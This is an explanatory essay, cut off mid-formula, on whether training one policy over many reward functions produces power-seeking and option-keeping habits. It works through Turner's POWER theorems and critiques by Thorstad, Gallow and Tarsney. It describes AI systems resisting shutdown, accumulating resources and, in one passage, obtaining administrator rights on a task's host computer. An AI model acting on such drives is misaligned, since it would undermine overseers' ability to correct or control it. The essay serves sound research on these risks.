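# Averaging reward over task distributions and the payoff of keeping options open

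## The argument from many tasks to general-purpose habits

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. Developers use them to train game-playing programs, robots and, increasingly, language models that write code, browse the web and operate other software. Developers seldom train such a language model on only one task. They may train it on thousands, each with its own scoring rule, and training then favours whatever raises the average score across all of them.

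Some researchers in AI safety draw a worrying inference from that average. The tasks reward different results, but many of those results have the same prerequisites, such as time, money, information, access to a computer, or a route to the result that the system has not closed off. Actions that secure these things should raise reward on many tasks, so training should repeatedly strengthen them. The trained system could then carry the habit into situations where nobody wanted it. How far the inference holds depends on details such as how long each task lasts and what the system knows about the task when it chooses.

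### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and the rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome is the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a long survey of the field, describes the standard model of this interaction, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which is rarely true outside games, so researchers use a partially observed version when the agent sees less.

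For instance, when a developer trains a language model to repair software, the state is the text and files available to the model, and an action is its next edit or command. The reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now, and γ is the discount rate (Murphy and many textbooks write "discount factor"), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This small difference gives the agent an incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, a discount rate of 1 − 1/T makes the agent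 act as if only about the next T steps counted, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps and γ = 0.99 to about 100.

Most training is divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. When an episode ends, a reset returns the environment to a starting state. A conversation with a chatbot is an episode of unpredictable length, since both the user and the chatbot influence when it ends. In a software task, the reset usually means a fresh copy of the files. The reset removes whatever the agent built up in the environment during the attempt, so only the changes that training made to the policy carry over.

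With many tasks there is one more layer of averaging. Call the set of training tasks, together with how often each one comes up, the task distribution. If task i comes up with probability pᵢ, and Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on that task, then the multitask objective is

J(π) = p₁V₁(π) + p₂V₂(π) + … + pₙVₙ(π).

In practice, the training algorithm samples a task rather than computing J directly. It runs the policy on that task and shifts the network's parameters so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more likely. It repeats this a very large number of times, always updating the same network.

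A "task" can be one of many reward functions in a single environment, or an entire MDP that may have its own dynamics as well as its own rewards. Murphy calls the first case multi-goal learning and the second multi-task learning. The argument about general-purpose habits is easiest to state for the multi-goal case.

It also matters whether and when the agent learns which task it faces. A task-conditioned policy receives the task as an input before it acts, like Murphy's goal-conditioned policy, which takes in the goal alongside the state, while a task-blind policy never learns the task. Other agents learn it partway through an episode, as an assistant does when a user's first message is vague and the second is specific.

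Averaging over tasks can favour a state that no task rewards. In a toy example, a robot stands at a junction. On its left, a door opens into room A and locks behind it. On its right, a corridor leads to a hall with doors to rooms B, C, D and E. There are five equally frequent tasks, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching a different room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching room A takes one step and is worth 0.9, while reaching any other room takes two steps and is worth 0.81. The best task-conditioned policy turns left for room A and right for the other four, averaging about 0.83. If the robot instead has to turn the same way every time and learns its task only after the turn, always turning right averages about 0.65 and always turning left averages 0.18. The average favours going to the hall, which gives no reward on any task, because the hall leads to four of the five rewarded rooms.

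### Instrumental convergence

The idea that very different goals call for the same means predates the training of large models on many tasks. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives include protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

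The best-known illustration is a chess-playing robot described in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short conference presentation. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very poor outcome by the standard of its own goal. A capable enough robot would therefore act to prevent it, although nobody gave it a goal of survival. Almost any goal also gives a reason to get more resources, because space, time, free energy and matter help achieve it.

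In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this observation into the instrumental convergence thesis, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) summarises as the claim that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in theorems about optimal behaviour under random reward functions. This literature uses the term "instrumental resources" for means that are useful for reaching many different goals, such as time, money, access or information.

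The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Ngo and colleagues point out that survival is then useful to the machine only until it has fetched the coffee, which limits the thesis. A goal that extends further into the future makes survival useful for longer.

The argument so far does not depend on training or on there being many tasks. The chess robot has a single goal, and it protects itself because it foresees what would happen if it did not. An agent that could not plan that far ahead would not come to protect itself this way.

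### From what an agent plans to what training produces

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the first author of that paper, distinguishes two claims about convergence that are often conflated. The first is that a finished agent, once deployed, works out that resources would help it achieve its goals and tries to acquire them. The second, Ngo's training convergence thesis, is that a wide range of environments in which developers might train a general AI would produce goal-directed behaviour aimed at the same few ends, including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

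This can happen in two ways. The trained agent may pursue resources as a means to some other learned goal. Or training may instil the pursuit of resources as an end in itself, because agents with that disposition scored better. In the second case, the agent does not need to work out that resources are useful, because the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network, has in effect already selected for pursuing them. Evolution similarly left humans with a liking for status and food that does not depend on calculating their benefits.

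One objection to the original thesis is that we can infer little about the goals of real systems from a claim about most possible goals, since developers do not draw goals at random. Restating the thesis in terms of training rather than agents addresses this objection by starting from environments and reward functions that people might really use, but the conclusions then depend on what those environments contain. By Ngo's account, an agent trained where self-improvement is impossible would not acquire self-improvement as an end, though it might still recognise its usefulness after deployment. Optimisers also search locally, so they strengthen only behaviour that the agent happens to try during training. An agent could therefore fail to learn a strategy that would earn high reward on every task.

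Ngo, Chan and Mindermann put the same idea in terms of correlation. They assume that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They then list ways an unwanted goal could correlate with reward, including spurious correlations. They note that many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this with the human desire for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors.

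"Spurious" is a slightly odd word here, because getting the resource does cause the reward on these tasks. The correlation is spurious only in the sense that the developers wanted the task done and did not want the resource for its own sake.

They also make two points about the strength of the claim. The correlation does not have to be perfect, because a policy might learn the general goal together with narrow exceptions for the few tasks where it does not help. And a wider range of training tasks would remove many accidental correlations. Variety should therefore remove habits that happened to work on a handful of similar tasks, but among the habits that remain, those that help nearly everywhere should be over-represented. If that is right, a developer who broadens the mix to fix one kind of misgeneralisation could be selecting for another.

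For resources in particular, Ngo and colleagues' position paper offers a plausible mechanism but no direct test. In the closest experiment they cite, which is small, an agent that had learned to open boxes with keys kept collecting keys it could not use.

*Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* points out that training and deployment differ in several respects, and that an argument should name the one it relies on. The argument from many tasks relies on reward changing the policy. It therefore applies both to a laboratory run before release and to a system that keeps learning from its users afterwards. It does not apply to a frozen model that plans its way to a resource, which falls under the original thesis.

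### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers train one policy on many tasks and adjust it to raise the return averaged over the task distribution.
2. The tasks reward different outcomes, but many of these outcomes are easier to reach from the same few intermediate states, in which the agent holds some instrumental resource or still has many routes open.
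3. An action that leads to such a state adds a little to the return on many tasks, and the small gains add up. Out of 1,000 equally frequent tasks, an action that raises the return by 0.05 on 800 of them adds 0.04 to the average, while an action that turns failure into full success on a single task adds 0.001.
4. Training makes actions more likely when a better return follows them, so it reinforces the widely useful action more often, and in more varied circumstances, than an action that serves one task.
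5. Because all the tasks train the same network, the network learns a general tendency to secure the resource or keep the routes open, instead of a separate routine for each task.
6. The tendency carries over to new tasks, including tasks that do not call for it.

The result would be a convergent drive, meaning a learned tendency to pursue a resource or keep options open across tasks, whether or not doing so helps with the task at hand. The first four steps concern what earns more reward on average, and the last two concern what the network learns, so a reader could accept the first four and still doubt the conclusion.

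### Six conditions

The steps rely on six conditions, some about the tasks and some about the agent and its training.

- The tasks share an environment and differ mainly in what they reward. If one task takes place in a spreadsheet and the next on a chessboard, there may be no single action that could pay off in both.
- Rewards fall evenly enough over the possible outcomes. If most tasks pay for the same narrow outcome, the average favours the direct route to it, however many other routes that closes off.
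- The agent chooses before it fully knows the task, or else one tendency governs its behaviour across many tasks. Option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known about what is wanted, arises in the first case, while in the second the agent has no separate policy for each task and the average decides which shared tendency does best.
- Episodes last long enough for the effort to pay for itself. Securing a resource or putting off a commitment takes steps, and the reward that makes up for them has to arrive before the episode ends and before discounting shrinks it too far.
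- What the agent secures stays useful until the reward depends on it. Money that a reset wipes out, or a password that expires before the agent needs it, adds nothing to the return.
- Training turns a high average payoff into a general tendency. A network with a separate routine for each task could earn the same average return, so something about the network or the training algorithm has to favour the shared habit.

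## Theorems on what most reward functions favour

The best-known theorems on this subject start from a strong version of one of the conditions just listed, that rewards fall evenly enough over the possible outcomes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) held an environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. The results described here are from the version they published in 2021, and most later theorems on power-seeking build on its model.

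The agent in this model already has a reward function and pursues it perfectly, and the proofs don't involve training. They are therefore relevant only to the early steps of the argument from many tasks, which concern what earns reward.

### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small environment of eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return.

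- Shutting down leads to a single state that the agent cannot leave.
- Going left leads through an entrance to two states, here called L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 for ever or alternate between L1 and L2, but it cannot stay in L2.
- Going right leads through an entrance to R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either one or move between them.

For any policy, we can count the agent's visits to each state, weighting a visit after t steps by γ^t. Turner and colleagues call the resulting list of counts a visit distribution. With γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there has a count of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for L1 and zero for every other state. If it alternates between L1 and L2 instead, the counts are 4/3 for L1 and 2/3 for L2. The policy's return is the sum of each state's count times its reward.

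This separates what the environment allows from what the reward function favours. Formally, the agent's options at a state are the set of visit distributions available from it. The shutdown state has one and L1 has two. R1 has three, but one of them, alternating between R1 and R2, is never better than staying in whichever gives more reward, so it can be left out of the theorems.

Now take a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function R, find the best return that any policy could earn from state s, written V\*(s), and average these over the distribution. The result is the average optimal value of s. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to it. They subtract R(s), the reward of the state where the agent already is, because the agent can no longer affect that. They also rescale, because the return usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This gives their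 measure of power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Roughly, POWER is the reward per step that an agent could expect from state s onwards if it acted optimally for whatever reward function it had. The agent picks its best policy separately for each reward function, so POWER describes an agent that knows which one it has.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. From R1, the agent can collect the higher of the R1 and R2 rewards at every step. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. L1 falls in between because the agent can visit L2 only every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

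The gain from extra options shrinks quickly. If the agent could move in one step to any of n states and stay there, the same calculation would give a POWER of n/(n + 1), so a second option would add about 0.17 and a hundredth about 0.0001.

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Turner and colleagues separately define an action's optimality probability as the probability that a reward function drawn from the distribution makes that action optimal. The table gives both measures for the three moves in the small environment, with the same uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, where only the long-run average reward matters.

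| First move | POWER of the next state | Probability that the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

Going right is optimal more often than either of the other two moves, but one of those two is better for slightly more than half of the reward functions.

### What "most" means

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the one possible reward function gives reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER and shutting down is certain to be optimal. Turner and colleagues permuted rewards to get a result that did not depend on choosing one distribution.

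A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but changes which states get them. If a reward function gives 3 for shutdown and 1 for R2, for instance, one of its permutations gives 1 for shutdown and 3 for R2. A reward function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. For example, Turner and colleagues say that right is better than left for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make right better as make left better, ignoring ties. They also permute distributions of rewards and apply the same test to them.

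"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, since an even split also satisfies it. A reward of 1 on a single state and 0 elsewhere has eight permutations, of which three favour right over left, three favour left over right, and two favour neither. With a reward of 1 on two states, and counting only the long-run average, 11 of the 28 permutations favour right and 9 favour left.

Right cannot lose such a vote, because everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right. Let R be any reward function, and let R′ be the same function after exchanging the two entrances, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. Write left(R) for the best return the agent can get under R by going left, and right(R) for the best it can get by going right. If left is strictly better under R, then

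right(R′) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R′).

The first inequality holds because the agent can copy its best left-hand route on the right, where it meets the same rewards under R′. The last holds because any left-hand route under R′ has a counterpart on the right under R. So each reward function that favours left has a match that favours right. Different functions that favour left have different matches, because making the exchange twice restores the original function.

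### The theorems

Proposition 6.9 generalises this example and holds at every discount rate. Suppose the visit distributions available after action a include a relabelled copy of those available after action b. If b never leads back to the state where the agent is choosing, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions now, then a is also optimal at least as often as b for most distributions. The advantage is strict when a offers another route that is uniquely best for some reward function and has no counterpart after b, meaning that the same claim is false with a and b exchanged.

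In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example. Before a trip to the shops, you can ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of your life. After asking politely, you can still do everything you could have done after the insult, and some other things too. Turner called the condition "delicate" because it requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another.

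Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the single state or repeating cycle in which the agent ends up, not on what happens on the way. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns worth having. Then, for most reward distributions, optimal policies end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller.

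Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent can reach another such state, optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the first one, and a third such state makes the tendency strict. The agent may still pass through the first state. For example, a robot that could idle at one spot in a room will tend not to settle there, but it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so it can end up elsewhere only by never entering.

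Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. A ghost is close, and if the player moves left, they run into it and reach a game-over screen that shows the final position and never changes. If the player moves another way, they can still reach thousands of long-run patterns, including loops through the level and game-over screens from later stages. The corollary implies that not going left is optimal for most reward functions over the game's states, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own scoring.

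The result depends on how the modeller describes the game. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen, with no score or position shown. Turner agreed that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive, and suggested modelling agents that discount the future slightly instead. The end screen should have little effect on whether a capable player avoids ghosts, so the average-reward model seems to be a poor guide in such cases.

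### Limits of the results

The theorems require exact symmetries, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding condition. Many environments have repeated structure, such as several similar rooms, but irregular transition probabilities can break the exact symmetry. Turner told AXRP he suspected that a tiny change to one transition probability would not overturn the conclusion, but he did not offer a proof.

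The proofs also assume that the environment is finite and fully observed, and that the agent acts optimally, which learned policies rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach to a range of non-optimal decision-makers. Turner said in the interview that the first paper alone should not significantly change anyone's estimate of real-world risk.

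An action that leads to a state with greater POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. North keeps three long-run outcomes within reach and north-east only two of them, but north is the slower route to those two. Turner compared this to having a device that can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one place. You could spend a step upgrading it to reach that place too, but for nearly every destination you would do better to leave at once. POWER averages the size of the gains, whereas optimality probability measures only how often an action is optimal, so a large gain on a few reward functions can raise POWER without raising optimality probability.

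The theorems also do not specify how large the majority is. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds lower bounds under which the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

The theorems do not mention resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, as an extrapolation, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Deriving this from the theorems would require showing that the set of outcomes available to an agent with money or computing power contains a copy of the set available without it, even after accounting for what the agent gives up to get it.

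### From permutations to a task list

Counting permutations gives every arrangement of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Pac-Man awards points for eating dots, and a robot hand might earn reward for solving a Rubik's cube. Most permutations of these reward functions would reward unrelated game screens or hand positions, which no designer would choose to do.

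A developer who trains on many tasks has, in effect, replaced the orbit with a list of reward functions and a frequency for each. Part of the proof survives the change. For any reward function R and its mirror image R′, the inequalities above give right(R′) ≥ left(R) and right(R) ≥ left(R′), and adding them gives

right(R) + right(R′) ≥ left(R) + left(R′).

So if every task on the list has a mirror image that comes up equally often, the average best return is at least as high on the right as on the left. The developer only has to include one symmetry that maps the smaller set of options into the larger, not all the permutations.

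Without that balance, the number of options no longer determines which action is optimal on most tasks. Suppose 70% of tasks reward staying in L1, 15% reward R1 and 15% reward R2. Going left is optimal on 70% of tasks, and adding a thousand states on the right would not change this unless some task rewarded them. The end of an episode is a practical example. Under the permutations, the game-over screen in Pac-Man is one outcome among thousands. But if an agent earns its reward by submitting a finished answer, which ends the episode, nearly all its tasks reward reaching the end.

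A task list can also favour an action more strongly than the theorems do. The theorems guarantee only that the larger set of options is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the smaller set. If every task on a list requires a network connection, getting connected is optimal for all of them, and showing this requires no symmetry argument. The robot at the junction in the previous section is a milder case, since four of its five tasks gave reward for rooms on the right.

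The theorems therefore give a reason to expect agents to keep their options open when nothing is known about the reward functions. But a developer knows the reward functions, or could look them up, and how often each one actually occurs then matters more than the symmetry between them.

### Dreamland and the actual agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects directly to the counting of states. The paper replaces the shutdown state in the same small environment with "Dreamland", a large region in which every state leads to every other in one step. The agent can never leave, and the states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or the right. Turner and colleagues' own result then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

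Thorstad poses a dilemma. If agents really would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to neutralise them, and the threat would not last. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, and value them alike, then the number of states does not predict what it will do. So the fact that shutdown is a single state would be no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

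The second answer seems right for trained agents. Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent's reward function distinguishes between states there and rewards some of them highly. No developer sets a thousand tasks that each reward a different state in Dreamland, so the region would add almost nothing to the average return, however large it was. The average return on each side of a choice depends on how many outcomes the tasks reward there, and how often. This concedes Thorstad's main point, that the number of states by itself is not evidence. But if no task rewards being shut down and many reward things the agent can do only while running, avoiding shutdown still raises the average return, whether the modeller represents shutdown as one state or a million.

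Thorstad's other main objection is that permutations reveal little about any particular agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, and R1 and R2 at 1 each will shut itself down. If the values of shutdown and R2 are exchanged, it will go right, and if those of shutdown and L1 are exchanged instead, it will go left. But the agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad therefore thinks the theorems must be read as a claim about luck, that the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values. For agents with some capacity to learn values, trained in reasonable environments, Thorstad finds this implausible. Similarly, a person who helps an old lady across the street could not easily have been someone who would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes multiplies the permutations that favour crime, but barely changes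 the chance that this person commits one.

The objection is strong against a forecast about one agent with one settled goal. Turner and colleagues answer part of it in advance, arguing that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid one that rewards harmful power-seeking. The argument from many tasks is less vulnerable to the objection because the training tasks supply the alternative reward functions, so nobody has to imagine them. Thorstad's reply also assumes that training environments are reasonably well chosen, which is the point in question if many of the tasks reward the same instrumental resource.

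Thorstad adds that even a successful proof would fall well short of establishing the catastrophe that people cite it to support. POWER is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Resisting shutdown is also different from disempowering people. This is correct. On its own, the argument from many tasks supports at most a tendency to secure useful things, and how much harm would follow depends on what the agent is willing to do to secure them.

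### Options without disempowerment

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory and finds a bias towards keeping options open. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if it were better than all the later ones. With ten prizes and no reason to expect any particular one to be the best, she takes the first only one time in ten.

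Gallow argues that this is not a bias towards survival or towards taking power from people. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Other things equal, she is more likely to play, because playing may lead to further choices. A future without people might also offer her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

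The roulette case is somewhat artificial, because surviving by the safe route leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. In most environments, an agent must stay alive to have further choices, so the same bias favours survival. Still, the example shows that the bias does not always favour survival, and the point about people is harder to answer. Whether other people add to an agent's options or take them away depends on the situation, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not settle it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which may seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

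Gallow makes another change that considerably weakens the convergence thesis. Turner and colleagues let the agent care only about which states it visits, but Gallow lets Sia care about everything that distinguishes one course of events from another, including which choice she made. For example, she might want to calculate the digits of π and dislike taking a break to gather resources for it. If her desires about such matters are random too, then in any one-off choice between two acts she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail.

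Commenters on a draft questioned this way of spreading probability over desires, and Gallow asked them which distribution would be better. For a system trained on many tasks, the task distribution is an obvious candidate, at least for the question of what training rewards. The score on a typical software task depends on whether the program passes its tests, not on how the agent got there. When a task is scored this way, no penalty for acquiring a resource offsets its usefulness, and the main drawback of acquiring it is the time it takes. Scoring rules that penalise particular methods would bring such a task closer to Gallow's model.

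### Where power gives no answer

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis without assuming discounted rewards or a particular kind of environment. In the model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and assigns utilities only to the final outcomes. A "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes symmetrically, rules out no pattern of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about.

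If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If it extends the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. With a little idealisation, this supports the familiar examples of survival and free information. An agent that survives can do nothing, so it still has the lottery it would have had if it were destroyed. An agent that gets free information can still act as it would have without it.

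However, most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what random agents are likely to choose. The proof uses two positions that offer different kinds of control over n possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome and then gets each of the others with equal probability. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/(n + 2), while each of the others has probability 1/(n + 2).

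Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an easy-to-please agent values one of them at 0 and the other nine at 1. Ruling out the bad outcome gives this agent an expected utility of 1, and boosting a good one gives it about 0.92. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0, expects 0.11 from ruling out a bad outcome and 0.25 from boosting the good one. The easy-to-please agent therefore does better by avoiding its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent does better by making its one good outcome more likely. The three assumptions about random agents don't determine which kind of agent is more common, so they can't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

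Knowing the training tasks makes it easier to tell which kind of power is useful. If most of them give a reward of 1 for a narrow set of results and 0 for everything else, as a strict software test does, they resemble the hard-to-please case, and the useful kind of power is the ability to bring about one specific result. Tasks that mainly penalise rare disasters resemble the other case. Two developers could therefore both train on broad mixes of tasks but reinforce quite different kinds of control.

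Tarsney also argues that these differences matter little when an agent could gain absolute power, or something close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent of this kind could do better than to have it. Almost all of these agents would find near-absolute power nearly as attractive, unless their alternative is already very good or they would lose a lot by seeking power. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about a superhuman agent with a good chance of dominating the world than about one of many competing agents, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

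The same reasoning works on a smaller scale. Administrator rights on the computer that hosts a software task could let an agent bring about almost any result the task might reward. If those rights are easy to obtain and last until the scoring, they would help on nearly every task that runs on that computer, whatever it rewards.

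## Why options are worth keeping only if the task becomes known later

Keeping several options open helps an agent only if it will later learn something it can use to choose between them. An agent that knows its task from the start can go directly to what the task rewards, while one that never learns its task has no basis for choosing later. Administrator rights, by contrast, can help even an agent that already knows its task, because many tasks call for them.

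### Averaging rewards and averaging best returns

Suppose the tasks share one environment and differ only in their rewards. A task-blind agent gets no hint of which task it faces, not even from rewards it collects along the way. It therefore behaves the same way on every task and visits each state equally often on all of them. Its return on any task is the sum of each state's visit count times that state's reward, so averaging the returns gives the same number as averaging the rewards first:

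p₁V₁(π) + p₂V₂(π) + … + pₙVₙ(π) = V(π) under R̄

Here R̄ is the mean reward function, which gives each state its average reward over the task distribution. The task-blind agent in effect has a single task: to maximise R̄.

POWER averages in the other order, taking the best return for each reward function first. Turner's thesis compares the two orders in a short proof:

max over π of V(π) under R̄
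= max over π of [average over R of V(π) under R]
≤ average over R of [max over π of V(π) under R]

The first step is the identity above. The inequality holds because the policy that does best on average cannot beat the best policy for a given task on that task. Turner calls the difference between the last line and the first the value of reward information, which is what an agent gains, on average, by learning its task before it acts instead of never learning it. This value is never negative, and it is zero only if one policy is optimal on every task. Turner leaves open when it is small.

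The inequality also follows from a result that Jacob Stavrianos proved and Turner includes. The best return on the sum of two reward functions is at most the sum of the best returns on each, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies the best return by the same number, so the best return is a convex function of the rewards (the thesis has "concave", evidently a slip). The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values.

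The order of averaging can decide whether an agent prefers to keep options open. In the previous section's eight-state environment, going right led to more POWER than shutting down. But with the same uniform rewards, the mean reward is 1/2 in every state, so a task-blind agent expects 1/2 per step whether it goes right or shuts down.

### Four rooms

A smaller example shows how the cases differ. Four tasks come up equally often, and each gives a reward of 1 for reaching a different room: L, X, Y or Z. At the start, one door leads into L and another leads to a hub with doors to X, Y and Z. The agent cannot undo either choice, and it can enter only one room. Unlike the robot at the junction in the first section, it loses no reward by taking the longer route.

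If the agent knows its task before it moves, it always earns 1. It uses the hub on three of the four tasks, but only because the hub is on the way to those rooms. When the task is to reach L, it takes the door. Someone who saw the agent's movements but didn't know its tasks could easily mistake its use of the hub for a preference for keeping options open.

If the agent never learns its task, it earns 1/4 on average by either route. In the hub it can still choose among three rooms, but it can only guess. The value of reward information is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

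If the agent learns its task just after its first move, it earns 3/4 on average by going to the hub and 1/4 by going through the door. This is the only case in which the hub earns more because it leaves a choice open.

Now let the task of reaching L have frequency p, and let the other three tasks share the rest equally.

| When the agent learns its task | Average return through the door | Average return through the hub | Best first move |
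|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first move | Varies with the task | Varies with the task | Door for L, hub for X, Y and Z |
| Just after its first move | p | 1 − p | Hub if p is below 1/2 |
| Never | p | (1 − p)/3 | Hub if p is below 1/4 |

When p is between 1/4 and 1/2, the best first move depends on whether the agent will learn its task. At p = 0.4, an agent that will never learn its task should take the door, which is worth 0.4, because the hub is worth only 0.2 to it. An agent that will learn its task after moving should go to the hub, which is worth 0.6 to it. Above 1/2, the door is better for both agents. Adding rooms to the hub would not change the 1/2 threshold as long as L kept the same share of the tasks. It would make the hub worse for the task-blind agent, which would have to guess among more rooms.

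The agent may also be unsure whether it will ever learn its task. If it learns the task after the first move with probability q, and otherwise never does, the hub is worth (1 − p)(1 + 2q)/3. With four equally frequent tasks, this exceeds the door's value by q/2, so the hub's advantage is proportional to the probability that the agent learns its task.

The returns in the middle row also apply to an agent that knows its task but makes the same first move on every task. Such an agent does better on average by going to the hub first whenever p is below 1/2. So a shared first move that keeps options open can give a higher average return even when every task is known in advance, but an agent that adjusts its first move to the task does better still.

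### When the task arrives partway through

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a general treatment of agents that learn their task late. In its model, an assistant can observe the state of the environment, but only a human knows the reward function. At some random time the human reveals it in full, and the assistant then follows an optimal policy for it. Until then, the assistant cannot learn anything about the reward function or affect when the human reveals it. The paper's examples include an Uber driver without a customer, who may wait where they can quickly reach a range of likely customers, and an empty restaurant, which prepares for a range of orders.

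They prove that the assistant's expected return, rescaled by 1 − γ, is the sum of two parts:

(1 − γ) × the expected discounted sum of R̄ up to the reveal
+ the expected value of γ^(t+1) × POWER(sₜ)

Here t is the time when the task is revealed, and sₜ is the assistant's state at that time. The first part is the mean reward the assistant collects before the reveal. The second is its ability to do well on whatever task it then receives. As the expected time of the reveal goes to infinity, the second part vanishes, and the best the assistant can do is maximise the mean reward. If the task is revealed immediately, the assistant never has to act without knowing it.

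The four rooms fit this formula. Suppose the agent stays in the room it enters and collects the reward at every step, and only the long-run average counts. Then the hub has a POWER of 3/4 and L has a POWER of 1/4, which match the returns of the agent that learns its task after one move.

Turner and colleagues also identify when only one part matters. If the mean reward is the same in every state, the assistant should consider only POWER, and if POWER is the same everywhere, it should consider only the mean reward. Uniform random rewards are an example of the first case. Many actual task lists would not be, because nearly all their tasks share some preferences, such as a penalty for crashing the program. An agent can act on those preferences without knowing its task.

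The result becomes simpler when the reveal has the same probability q at every step. Before the reveal, the assistant should act like an agent with an ordinary, fixed reward function,

R′(s) = (1 − q) × R̄(s) + q × average over R of V\*(s),

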